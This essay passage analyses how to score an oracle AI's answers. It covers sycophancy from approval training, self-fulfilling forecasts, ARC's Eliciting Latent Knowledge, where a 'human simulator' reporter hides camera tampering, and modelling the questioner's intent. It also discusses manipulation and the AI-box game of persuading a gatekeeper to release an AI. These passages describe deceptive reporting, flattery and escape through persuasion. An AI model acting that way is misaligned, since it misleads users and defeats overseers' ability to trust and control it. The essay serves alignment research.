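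This is good evidence that designers can't cure sycophancy just by removing ratings, but weaker evidence that approval is harmless. The models have three to eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and other developers may give ratings more weight. Example answers can also bring the influence of approval into the earlier stage. OpenAI's examples, for instance, come from people or from existing models, and those models may have learned from ratings.

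### Karnofsky's report function

Measuring understanding avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't matter whether the questioner enjoyed the answer. The idea came up in the debate about tools. In an exchange of emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed whether a very powerful AI system could work like Google Maps. Karnofsky set out his design as a few lines of pseudocode, which do the following:

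1. `construct_utility_function` takes the user's input and works out what they want.
2. `prediction_function` predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. The program scores every predicted outcome with the user's utility function and keeps the action that scores highest.
4. `report` shows this action to the user.

Karnofsky thought only the prediction function would have to do more than people and computers already could. The report function would divide the action into its parts and display predictions for different times and assumptions. He asked Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported research on AI risk, which function worried him, and Tallinn named the prediction function.

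Yudkowsky thought the report function was a serious difficulty too. In his reply to Karnofsky's later critique, he gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue advising a player to move a pawn or lose the game. If the player asks why, the full answer is a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. The report function needs some way to compare the many possible explanations and choose one. Yudkowsky restated its task as modelling the user and the universe, predicting how well the user's beliefs would match reality after each explanation, and choosing an explanation on that basis.

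Scoring answers by the questioner's approval or understanding is much more demanding than displaying a route on a map. According to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky thought that a utility function for a helpful oracle would probably be as hard to design as the goals of a safe AI agent. If Yudkowsky was right, a tool AI would need something similar inside its report function.

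One way to write an understanding score is to apply the quadratic rule to the reader's beliefs instead of the oracle's:

score(a) = −Σ (F − bₐ)², summed over the facts in question

F is 1 if a fact holds and 0 if it doesn't, and bₐ is the probability the questioner gives it after reading answer a. Suppose the east and west roads are open, and the questioner starts by giving each of the four roads a probability of 0.5. If they trust the oracle, some possible answers score as follows:

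- "east, west" leaves them certain and correct about every road, and scores 0;
- "the open roads are those that are open" teaches them nothing and scores −1;
- a camera feed in which they can make out only two of the roads scores −0.5;
- a compressed code that they can't read scores −1.

The score handles both trivial copies and unreadable codes because it counts only what the questioner learns from the answer. It also penalises a confident falsehood if the questioner believes it. For questions with checkable answers, the designers could measure the score by asking the questioner for probabilities before the facts are revealed.

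### A forecast that ends the search for a cure

An answer can make the questioner's beliefs match reality by improving the beliefs or by changing reality. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that there is no way, that the patient will soon die, and that this forecast is almost perfectly reliable. In a milder version, the patient loses hope, stops looking for a cure and dies. The forecast is self-fulfilling, so the patient's belief is accurate, and the death also gets rid of the disease at no cost.

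Yudkowsky used this to argue that the designers must choose among bad options. If they reward accurate beliefs, they can get the hopeless forecast. If they reward good outcomes, the oracle may give a false answer because acting on it leads to an outcome the oracle scores as good. If they reward the user's happiness, the oracle can score well by persuading the user to take drugs.

For example, suppose a treatment cures 60% of the patients who finish it, and nobody recovers without it. If the oracle answers honestly, five in six patients finish the treatment, so half of all patients recover, and they correctly put their chances at one half. If the oracle claims that the treatment always works, all the patients finish it. The understanding score below is the quadratic score for the patient's belief about their own recovery.

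| Answer | Understanding score | Chance of recovery | Happiness on reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will not recover" | 0 | 0% | lowest |
| "The treatment cures 60% of those who finish it" | −0.25 | 50% | moderate |
| "The treatment always works" | −0.40 | 60% | high |
| "You are already cured" | −1 | 0% | highest |

Each measure gives its highest score to a different bad answer. Adding measures together helps in this case. If recovery adds w points to the understanding score, the honest answer scores highest for any w between 0.5 and 1.5. But the right weight depends on the treatment, and sometimes no weight works. If the treatment cured 90% of those who finished it, and 80% of patients recovered after an honest answer, the claim that it always works would outscore the honest answer at any weight.

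A ban on false statements would exclude that claim but might not exclude "you will not recover", which comes true once the patient believes it. The designers could instead score only beliefs that the answer can't make true, such as the patient's estimate of how many people the treatment cured in past trials. Discouraging the patient would then not raise the score of a hopeless forecast. But the designers would need to know in advance which facts the patient needs to understand. They would also need to know those facts themselves, or they would reward beliefs that are merely popular.

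### Eliciting latent knowledge

The oracle may know more than anyone who could mark its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies this case using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's defences. It predicts what a camera would show after each possible series of actions, and carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

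Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. But to predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the tampering would happen. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a part of the system that uses what the rest has worked out to answer questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?" They suppose that people train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

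Two different reporters could do well in this training. The direct translator puts the system's own conclusion about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. They agree whenever people can see what happened. When a perfect fake has replaced the diamond, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

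If people labelled all the training cases correctly, both reporters would score perfectly, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would produce. Any mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, because it repeats them. In a hypothetical example from Astral Codex Ten, someone asks such a system for a great insight and is told that all problems are the fault of a group they already dislike.

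Harder training cases help only up to a point. One person could secretly tamper with the camera and label the result while another person watches the video. A reporter that imitates the watcher would then make mistakes. But a more thorough reporter could check for every trick a human might think of and still get a perfect score. It would fail later, when the system used a trick based on physics that no human understood.

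Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that might favour the direct translator:

- A penalty for complexity might work, because translating a few concepts seems simpler than imitating a whole human. But if the system thinks in terms of atoms, translating "how many people are in the room?" could be the more complicated task.
- A penalty for computing time might work, because the direct translator can reuse the system's own conclusions. It fails if imitating human reasoning is cheap enough, but the researchers thought this approach worth pursuing.
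- A penalty for inconsistency might catch a reporter that mentions tampering in one scene and not in an almost identical one where the evidence is harder to see. But a bad reporter could learn to give consistent stories.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" counts a method as a failure if a plausible case can be described in which it fails. The report therefore shows that several methods are not guaranteed to work, which is a weaker claim than saying that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

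### Looking inside the model

Research on the problem has continued, but the page for a later EleutherAI project, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, says there is still no surefire way to understand the beliefs of trained systems, and that the most common method is some form of asking the model what it thinks. This can be reasonable, but a human simulator would also answer the question.

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity while it answers. Yang and colleagues used 450 opinion questions, each with one answer that agreed with the user and one that disagreed. They compared the internal activity for the two kinds of answer to find a direction that separated them. They could make each of their three models more or less sycophantic by pushing the activity along this direction.

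This is evidence that training leaves a measurable trace of agreement with the user. But a human simulator could say that the diamond is safe when the user has expressed no opinion, and a detector for agreement might miss it. Yang and colleagues also mention research that found similar directions for truthfulness. Researchers usually look for such a direction using statements whose truth they already know, so they can't be sure that it still tracks the truth when people are wrong. Christiano and colleagues described the same uncertainty about going from easy cases to hard ones.

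### Better judges and better judgements

Designers who keep approval as the score can try to make it harder for bad answers to earn approval. The simplest improvement is to give the judges tools, such as a search engine or more cameras in the vault. This assumes the system hasn't influenced the evidence the tools show. Christiano and colleagues suggest cameras that watch one another, but they are uneasy about having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

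AI systems can also help people judge answers. In debate, two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to AI assistants. Roughly, these methods assume that people can divide a hard judgement into smaller ones until they can check the smallest themselves. They also need helpers that don't mislead the judge, which is partly what the methods are meant to produce.

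Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would be enough even if the helpers were honest, because training can find patterns in data without producing anything a person could understand. Their example is a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it to also explain why each protein folds as it does might cost far more. Assisted judges would then know less than the system whose answers they were judging, and the human simulator could imitate the assisted judges.

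Written criteria replace "which answer do you prefer?" with a list of things to look for. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, discourages sycophancy and forms part of the company's reward signals. In Naveed and Fain's tests, written instructions raised accuracy under pressure from 59.6% to 81.9%, but the accuracy-first assistant still gave more positive feedback in 65.2% of clear comparisons after the user said they liked the work. The Model Spec also failed to prevent the GPT-4o release. Criteria depend on their writers having thought of what can go wrong, and on whoever applies them being able to tell whether an answer meets them. For example, requiring answers to be true doesn't help a judge who can't tell whether they are.

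Designers could instead require the oracle to give reasons that a reader can check. This works well for the factors of 8,633, because one multiplication confirms them. But it assumes that a short, checkable reason exists, which is doubtful for Deep Blue's pawn move. In Yudkowsky's other example, a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as the oracle says. Checking the reasons also doesn't reveal what the oracle has left out. The oracle could prove that a treatment cures a disease without mentioning that it damages the liver.

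Judges might also do better with more time. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A questioner who has just read "yes, as you thought" will rate the answer differently after driving to the east road and finding a barrier. Delayed ratings rely on the questioner eventually finding out whether the answer was good, and on the answer not distorting their judgement in the meantime.

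That second assumption may fail even for ordinary advice. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice about personal conflicts made people more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Someone who has lost a friend this way may still approve of the advice a year later. Waiting longer to ask for a rating allows more facts to emerge, but it also leaves more time for the answer to influence the person judging it. In Armstrong's extreme cases, the future humans who approve of the summary have had their minds rewired. The answer couldn't influence his observer outside the universe, but designers can't ask such an observer for a rating, so the oracle would have to predict the rating.

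## Whether a good answer requires a model of the questioner's mind

Decision value, approval and understanding all depend on who asked. Designers have to choose which claims to score when they measure accuracy, and assume what the reader already knows when they measure brevity, though neither measure seems to depend on the questioner. Perhaps every adequate measure has to refer to the questioner's mind in some way.

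"Mind" covers several things that a system might model:

- language: what the questioner's words ordinarily mean, for example that an "open" road is one that traffic can use;
- knowledge: what they already believe, such as that the north road closed last week;
- purposes: whether they want to drive into town or to find a closed road and repair it;
- reactions: what they will think, feel and do after reading an answer.

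A system can be good at one of these and poor at the rest. A phrasebook covers only language, and an advertiser may predict customers' reactions well without knowing what they need.

A score can refer to the questioner's mind without the system using a model of that mind, and the reverse is also possible.

| | The system models minds | The system does not |
|---|---|---|
| The score refers to a mind | An oracle rewarded for the questioner's understanding, which predicts what they will believe | A printed bus timetable, which its designers judged by whether passengers could use it |
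| The score does not | An oracle that forecasts an election under a proper scoring rule | A calculator |

The forecasting oracle may have to model millions of voters, but its score depends only on the result. The timetable contains no model of passengers because its designers thought about passengers before they printed it. So the claim that a good answer requires a model of the questioner's mind could be about how answers are judged or about how the system produces them. The argument below concerns how answers are judged.

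### The argument for the requirement

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An ordinary question leaves open what would count as a good answer.
2. The questioner's knowledge and purposes settle what the words leave open.
3. So any measure that sorts good answers from bad ones has to take the questioner's knowledge and purposes into account.

There is good evidence for the first premise. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) cites a finding that over half the questions in Natural Questions, a large collection of real search queries, have several plausible answers. The answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the year, and the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on the film. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. Requests for advice usually leave much more open than these requests for short facts.

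The best-known support for the second premise comes from Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people in a conversation generally follow a Cooperative Principle, which is roughly to contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided it into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more so;
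- Quality: do not state what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for;
- Relation: be relevant;
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice's maxims are close to the measures that designers have considered for oracles. Quality corresponds to accuracy, Quantity to information and Manner partly to brevity. But only Quality can be applied without knowing who is listening and why. Grice compared conversation to practical work, in which a helper has to know what the job is. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects to be handed four, rather than two or six. Someone mixing a cake doesn't expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth may be useful later.

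Grice proposed his maxims to explain how people convey more than they literally state. They would make a poor specification for a machine, because "Be relevant" helps only someone who can already tell what is relevant. Grice himself found questions about relevance "exceedingly difficult" and left them for later work.

Grice also did not require full knowledge of the other person's mind. Two people mending a car share an immediate aim, but each may secretly plan to drive off and leave the other stranded. A helper can pass the right screws without knowing about such a plan. Grice therefore supports the second premise for purposes that both sides accept, which people can often work out from the situation.

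Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Dreams of Friendliness* considers a designer who wants an AI system to have no effect on the world except by answering the programmers' questions "the way the programmers meant them". Even a spinning hard disk pulls slightly on everything around it, so the system can't avoid all other effects, and somebody has to decide which ones count. The designer thinks the choice is obvious because people divide the world into events they would notice, but a machine might divide it quite differently. Yudkowsky argued that what the programmers meant isn't a natural category either, because nothing in the physical form of a question marks one reading as the intended one. If he is right, designers can define the intended reading only by referring to the people who asked.

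### Five test cases

The question "Is 8,633 a prime number?" is a problem for the first premise. The answer is "no" no matter who asks or why, so the oracle needs to know only what the words mean.

However, even a simple arithmetic question leaves open how much effort to spend on it. In the forum discussion *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a commenter wondered what would happen if an oracle that was asked for 1 + 1 devoted all the resources it could to looking for a contradiction in the Peano axioms, the usual foundation of arithmetic. Another replied that nobody would build such a thing, since people don't want their answers to approach infinite certainty. People do have that preference, but a score that rises with certainty and has no penalty for effort doesn't include it, so the designers have to add a limit.

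The limit also needs careful wording. When someone in the same discussion suggested 100 kilowatt-hours of energy, others objected that energy is never strictly consumed, and that an AI could use its allowance to build another machine to do the rest. Bostrom's limit of five seconds on certain circuits is easier to enforce. Any such limit reflects how much people value certainty, but designers can set it once without knowing anything about a particular questioner.

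A request for a proof in a formal language is an even clearer exception. A program checks each step, and the score is 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. The designers still have to exclude answers that just copy the question. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open mathematical problems in a formal language, writes a question about graphs by the mathematician Paul Erdős as a claim followed by "if and only if" and a blank for the answer. Anyone who copies the claim into the blank gets a statement that is trivial to prove. Allowing only "true" or "false" in the blank prevents this, again without reference to the questioner.

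The question "Is there a petrol station near here?" illustrates the argument that a good answer requires a model of the questioner's mind. The literal answer may be "yes", but most people who ask want to buy petrol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives Grice's example of a driver who says they are low on petrol and is told that there is a station around the corner. The driver will assume that the station is open and has petrol to sell, so the reply is bad if the speaker knows the station closed last year.

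The oracle doesn't have to study this particular driver, though. Its designers could build in the assumption that people who ask about petrol stations want fuel, which would nearly always be right. It would be wrong about someone who asks because they are thinking of buying a house on the street and are worried about traffic and fumes.

"How do I make a perfect battery?" is harder because the system can't assume a usual purpose. Batteries differ in how much energy they hold, how long they last, how safe they are and what they cost. In one thought experiment, the questioner asks for high energy density, easy recharging and no toxic waste. The system asks how much weight to give each property, then produces a design that needs a trillion dollars and a factory in orbit, because the questioner hadn't listed cost.

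Even a perfect model of the questioner's present mind might not contain the answer, because they may never have decided how much energy density they would give up to save money. The oracle would then have to predict what they would decide after comparing some real designs, and that decision might depend on which designs they saw first. So the second premise is wrong here, though in a way that makes the designers' task harder.

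A designer could leave the questioner out by specifying a different reader, such as a qualified battery engineer. The designer could then give the text to ten of these engineers and count how many can build the battery. This score still depends on readers' minds, but none of them has to be the questioner's. It would be less sensible to ask for a text that would explain the battery to anyone who reads it. A system that tried to maximise the share of readers who understood might start by teaching the alphabet, and no text would meet the requirement literally, since some readers are five years old and some don't know the language.

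The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that, outside mathematics and similar fields, a measure of good answers has to include somebody's judgement about what the answers are for. Designers can make that judgement in advance for typical questioners. Some of the remaining gaps depend on facts outside anyone's mind. For example, a television series may start on different dates in different countries, and the oracle could learn the country from the questioner's location. The oracle needs a model of the individual questioner's mind only when their knowledge or purposes are unusual, or when the question has no usual purpose, as with the battery.

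### Leaving the work to the questioner or to convention

Designers can avoid much of the need to infer a questioner's purposes by requiring questions in a formal query language, where each question has only one reading. Legg's passive probability distribution and Scientist AI both rely on exact queries. But whoever writes the query must then do the interpreting, and even specialists make mistakes when translating their own questions.

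*Formal Conjectures* documents several such mistakes. In one, the formal version omitted a condition from the original problem, which made the conjecture disprovable. Another arose because the source relied on an unstated convention that the question concerned only sufficiently large numbers. In Erdős's graph problem, the formal version fixed the set of points in advance instead of asking whether a suitable graph exists on any set of points. An oracle that answered these versions correctly would get full marks without telling mathematicians what they wanted to know.

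Some questions have no single exact version. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of Erdős's open problems for testing AI systems, includes a few that contained several candidate questions. Its compilers picked the one they thought best captured the "spirit" of the problem, which was usually the hardest. To choose, they needed a view of what interested Erdős, even though the result was a precise mathematical question.

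An oracle needs less skill if the questioner chooses the kind of answer from a menu. Someone who asks about the roads could choose between "one open road", "all the open roads" and "the closed roads", so the oracle wouldn't need to guess whether it is talking to a driver or a repair crew. But the designers have to foresee what people will want, and the menu doesn't help someone whose need isn't listed. A useful menu for the battery would have too many combinations of price, weight and lifetime for anyone to read.

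The oracle could also answer several readings of a question at once. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, and one sentence can give both. This is often the best solution for short facts. In Su and Cardie's sample, ambiguous questions had 4.3 readings on average, so most lists would be manageable. But a longer list is more likely to contain an error. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered every reading correctly for only 21% of the ambiguous questions when it had no documents to consult.

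Encyclopaedias are mostly written for a standard reader, and an oracle's answers could be too. The main advantage is that designers can test answers on a panel of people who resemble that reader. The disadvantage is that the answers suit other readers less well. A schoolchild can't use an explanation written for a battery engineer, and the engineer would waste time reading one written for a child.

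### Clarifying questions

The last alternative is for the oracle to ask what the questioner means. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it addresses the intended question and 0 otherwise, and the oracle can answer any reading correctly. Let p be the probability of the most likely reading, and c the cost of bothering the questioner. Answering immediately is worth p on average, and asking is worth 1 − c, so the oracle should ask when

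c < 1 − p

If asking for clarification carries a penalty of 0.05, an oracle that is 98% sure the questioner wants petrol should answer. When the question is about batteries and the oracle gives no set of preferences a probability above 0.1, it should ask.

The probability p describes the questioner's purposes, so an oracle that can ask clarifying questions still needs a model of those purposes, but the model can be much cruder. With this penalty for asking, the oracle only has to judge whether the most likely reading is more than 95% probable.

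It also has to offer sensible readings. Tang and colleagues call a more specific version of a question a valid clarification if it has exactly one answer and that answer is also a valid answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" meets the first condition but fails the second, because the original question was about the snake. Two clarifications are equivalent if they have the same answer. Tang and colleagues prove that each valid answer then matches exactly one group of equivalent clarifications, provided that every answer has at least one clarification. An oracle can therefore skip the clarifying question if every reading leads to the same answer.

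Asking the questioner takes time, and they may not know enough to reply. Someone who has never heard of "cycle life", the number of times a battery can recharge before it wears out, can't say how much of it they want. The oracle then has to explain the options, so it again needs a standard for good explanations.

The oracle also has a reason to ask leading questions if it is rewarded for correctly answering whichever question the person settles on. Suppose it is 95% sure who voiced the snake in one film and 60% sure about the other, and questioners are equally likely to mean either. If each correct answer earns a point, the oracle averages 0.775 points when it asks neutrally which film they mean, and 0.95 when it persuades everyone to choose the first film.

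Asking clarifying questions is also hard to reconcile with the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its output, because a clarifying question gets no reply unless somebody reads it. The designers could have a separate, weaker system decide how to interpret the user's question before it reaches the oracle.

### The question the person should have asked

Sometimes the oracle understands a question perfectly and can see that it is the wrong one. In the LessWrong series *Beyond Questions & Answers*, ozziegooen (2021) gives the example of someone who asks for the best way to get to a dentist's appointment that day. There are several possible replies:

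- "Take Route 83 at 6:30pm" answers the question as asked.
- "Your dentist is sick, so the appointment will be cancelled" answers an "enlightened" question, the one the person would have asked with more information and insight.
- "Borrow a generator tomorrow, because there may be a power cut" ignores the question and gives whatever advice would help the person most.

The generator may be the most valuable suggestion, but it is a strange answer to a question about a dentist. A measure that rewards the most helpful response would rank it first, making the question only a clue to what the person needs.

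According to ozziegooen, this would eventually make questions pointless. People ask because they believe the answerer doesn't know what they need or wouldn't mention it unprompted. A sufficiently capable and trusted answerer would tell them about the dentist before they thought to ask. Many students in a large lecture similarly ask nothing and trust the professor to cover whatever is important. *Dreams of Friendliness* had raised the same point in 2008, asking why an oracle that knew what people should ask would need human questioners.

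Turning an oracle into such a system takes almost no engineering. A program could ask it every minute what the most important thing for its user to know is, and whether that is worth an interruption. ozziegooen would call the resulting system an "informer", which sends people information they haven't requested. A "controller" is an extreme version that advises its users on nearly every decision, and so well that they would expect to do worse by ignoring it. It therefore runs their lives in practice, even though it has no formal power.

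This argument depends on an answerer that knows people's needs better than they do. ozziegooen thinks that for now the best response is almost always a direct answer to the question, or to a better version of it, because askers often know something important that the answerer doesn't. The argument also leaves out that people may ask questions to keep control of the subject. For example, a patient may ask a doctor only about a drug's side effects because they don't want to hear their chances of survival. ozziegooen recognises that askers may prefer a direct answer when the answerer thinks something else would help more, and expects such conflicts to be rare but possibly important.

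The "most helpful response" is the wrong measure for a system that is meant to remain an oracle. The enlightened question is a better target, but it is undefined until the designer decides how much extra information and insight to imagine the questioner having. With enough of both, they might have asked about the generator. One workable limit would be to correct only what the question presupposes. The question about the route presupposes an appointment, so the oracle should mention the cancellation. It would not have to bring up the electricity supply, because the question presupposes nothing about it.

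### How well language models infer what people mean

In 2008, machines were still far from reliably working out what an ordinary sentence meant. Language models now do this well enough that hundreds of millions of people use them, but they have handled unclear questions poorly in recent tests.

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which human annotators had labelled ambiguous. In one test, they asked each model to judge whether a question was ambiguous. In another, they told it to answer the question and recorded whether it asked for clarification. The table shows the results for five of the models when they had no documents to consult.

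| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often know a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The models rarely asked for clarification, but the second column suggests that they were worse at recognizing ambiguity than this conclusion implies, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. The instruction to answer directly probably discouraged clarifying questions.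 All these models are at least a year old, so newer ones may behave differently.

When given relevant documents, GPT-4o recognised only 62.4% of ambiguous questions, compared with 80.3% without them, and most models asked for clarification even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question has a clear answer. If so, a system that retrieves a page about the 2016 *Jungle Book* would be less likely to mention the 1967 film.

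The models also detected different kinds of ambiguity than people did. They relied too much on names shared by several people or things and too little on scope, as in the question about fighting in the First World War. This is a serious weakness for an oracle, since the right scope usually depends on why the person is asking.

An oracle can recognise only the readings of a question that it has learned. Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a given model can produce. They found that larger models could generally produce more of them, but even the strongest fell well short of the full number. A model that has learned about only one *Jungle Book* film will name that film's actor without warning that the question is ambiguous, and no rule about when to ask for clarification can help.

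Their method, CircleClar, estimates which answers a model really has available. It works as follows:

1. It asks the model several times for every plausible answer to the question.
2. For each candidate, the model writes a more specific question that should have that answer.
3. The model answers this specific question several times.
4. The method keeps the candidate if the model returns to it often enough, and more often than to any other answer.

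Tang and colleagues tested the method on general-knowledge questions and on requests for database queries. It recovered the available answers more accurately than any rival method in seven of twelve combinations of model and test. A system can use the number of answers the method finds to choose between answering, asking for clarification and abstaining, but the method cannot identify which film this person had in mind.

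Guessing why people ask a question is closer to what an oracle needs to do. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked people to name three goals someone might have in asking questions like "Do you have iced tea?" Of the responses, 42% concerned more specific aspects of the situation and 35% concerned getting the item or something that served the same function. Language models suggested broadly similar goals, but were less likely to mention social ones, such as getting something for a friend, and more likely to mention preferences, such as dietary restrictions. An oracle with this tendency might recommend a drink that suits the person asking when they are buying it for somebody else.

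None of these experiments varied what the questioner already knew, so they don't test whether a model would explain a road closure differently to a resident and a visitor. Making that adjustment is an equally important part of giving a good answer.

### Inferring a meaning and serving it

These results weaken Yudkowsky's 2008 argument in one way. "What the programmers meant" may not be a natural category, but a system can learn many unnatural categories from examples. "Polite" and "furniture" have no simple physical definition either, and language models use both words well. The text they learn from contains many cases of people asking questions, misunderstanding one another and explaining what they meant, so a designer no longer has to define intended meaning from scratch.

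A system can infer what someone means without having any reason to act on it. *Dreams of Friendliness* asks whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers as its questioners do, and warn them if an answer would lead them to lose something they value. An oracle rewarded for literal accuracy could work out that the questioner is driving a lorry towards a collapsed bridge and still answer "the east road is open", if the road is open as far as the bridge. Su and Cardie may have found a mild example of the same problem. They suggest that models don't point out ambiguity because raters reward direct answers, although they didn't test this explanation.

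Designers could try to close the gap by having one language model grade another's answers on how well they serve the intended question. This makes the learned category part of the reward. It should work well for ordinary answers, but it becomes less reliable as the oracle searches harder for a high grade.

Suppose one candidate answer in a million is excellent and gets full marks, but the marker also gives full marks to one bad answer in ten thousand. The marker is wrong about only 0.01% of the candidates, yet in a million candidates, about 100 bad answers and only one excellent answer would get full marks. An oracle that picked at random from the answers with full marks would choose a bad one about 99% of the time.

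Systems that compare a handful of plausible drafts are much less exposed to this problem, because few of the drafts are bizarre enough to fool the marker. Learned categories seem to answer Yudkowsky's worry for these systems. But he was concerned with far more powerful searches that can find extraordinary answers, and for those his worry remains largely intact.

### Using the same model to manipulate

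A system that understands its questioners better may also become better at misleading them. The driver who hears about a petrol station assumes that it is open, so a helpful speaker doesn't need to say so. A dishonest speaker can use the same assumption to send the driver to a closed station. The wallet thief in Potts's lecture misleads the owner in the same way. Grice noted that someone who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead, and the listener is misled because they expect cooperation.

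Designers can't entirely leave reactions out of an oracle's model of the questioner, because choosing a clear sentence involves predicting what the reader will take it to mean, which is a reaction. Without such predictions, an oracle given only a model of the questioner's language, knowledge and purposes couldn't identify "market days" as a phrase that visitors won't understand. Designers could perhaps limit the model to what readers will believe and exclude what they will feel or do, but beliefs are usually what a manipulator wants to change.

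*Dreams of Friendliness* argues that "human beings are not secure systems", and that a very capable AI confined to conversation could still influence people. Yudkowsky supported this with an informal experiment in which one person plays an AI in a box and tries to talk another into releasing it. The people playing the AI succeeded surprisingly often in such games. The games are weak evidence about real oracles, which might be much more or much less persuasive than the players, but they show that text alone can change the mind of someone who intended to resist.

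The risk of manipulation probably depends more on an oracle's reward than on its model of the questioner. If its score doesn't depend on how people react, as with a counterfactual oracle, it gains nothing by manipulating them. If the score does depend on their reactions, training can favour manipulative answers even in a system with a very crude model of people. For example, agreeing with whatever the user has just said requires only a crude model, but it can still raise approval. A detailed model increases the danger because the system can find a different weakness in each person.

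As a precaution, designers can withhold personal information that a question doesn't need, so that the oracle writes for a standard reader and can't tailor its persuasion to one person. They can also use one system to propose a plan and another to explain its advantages and drawbacks. A system that is rewarded when people approve its plan has an incentive to explain the plan in the most flattering way. A separate system would not have that incentive if its reward didn't depend on whether people accept the plan.

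Neither precaution deals with dependence, which *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists alongside traps and social engineering as a danger to the people who use an oracle. The paper still describes oracles as strictly safer than unrestricted AI systems. Dependence doesn't require deception. A driver who has followed good directions for ten years may no longer know the roads well enough to notice a mistake. A model of the questioner's knowledge could help if the oracle used it to teach the driver the roads, but a driver in a hurry would probably rate a simple instruction to turn left more highly than a lesson.
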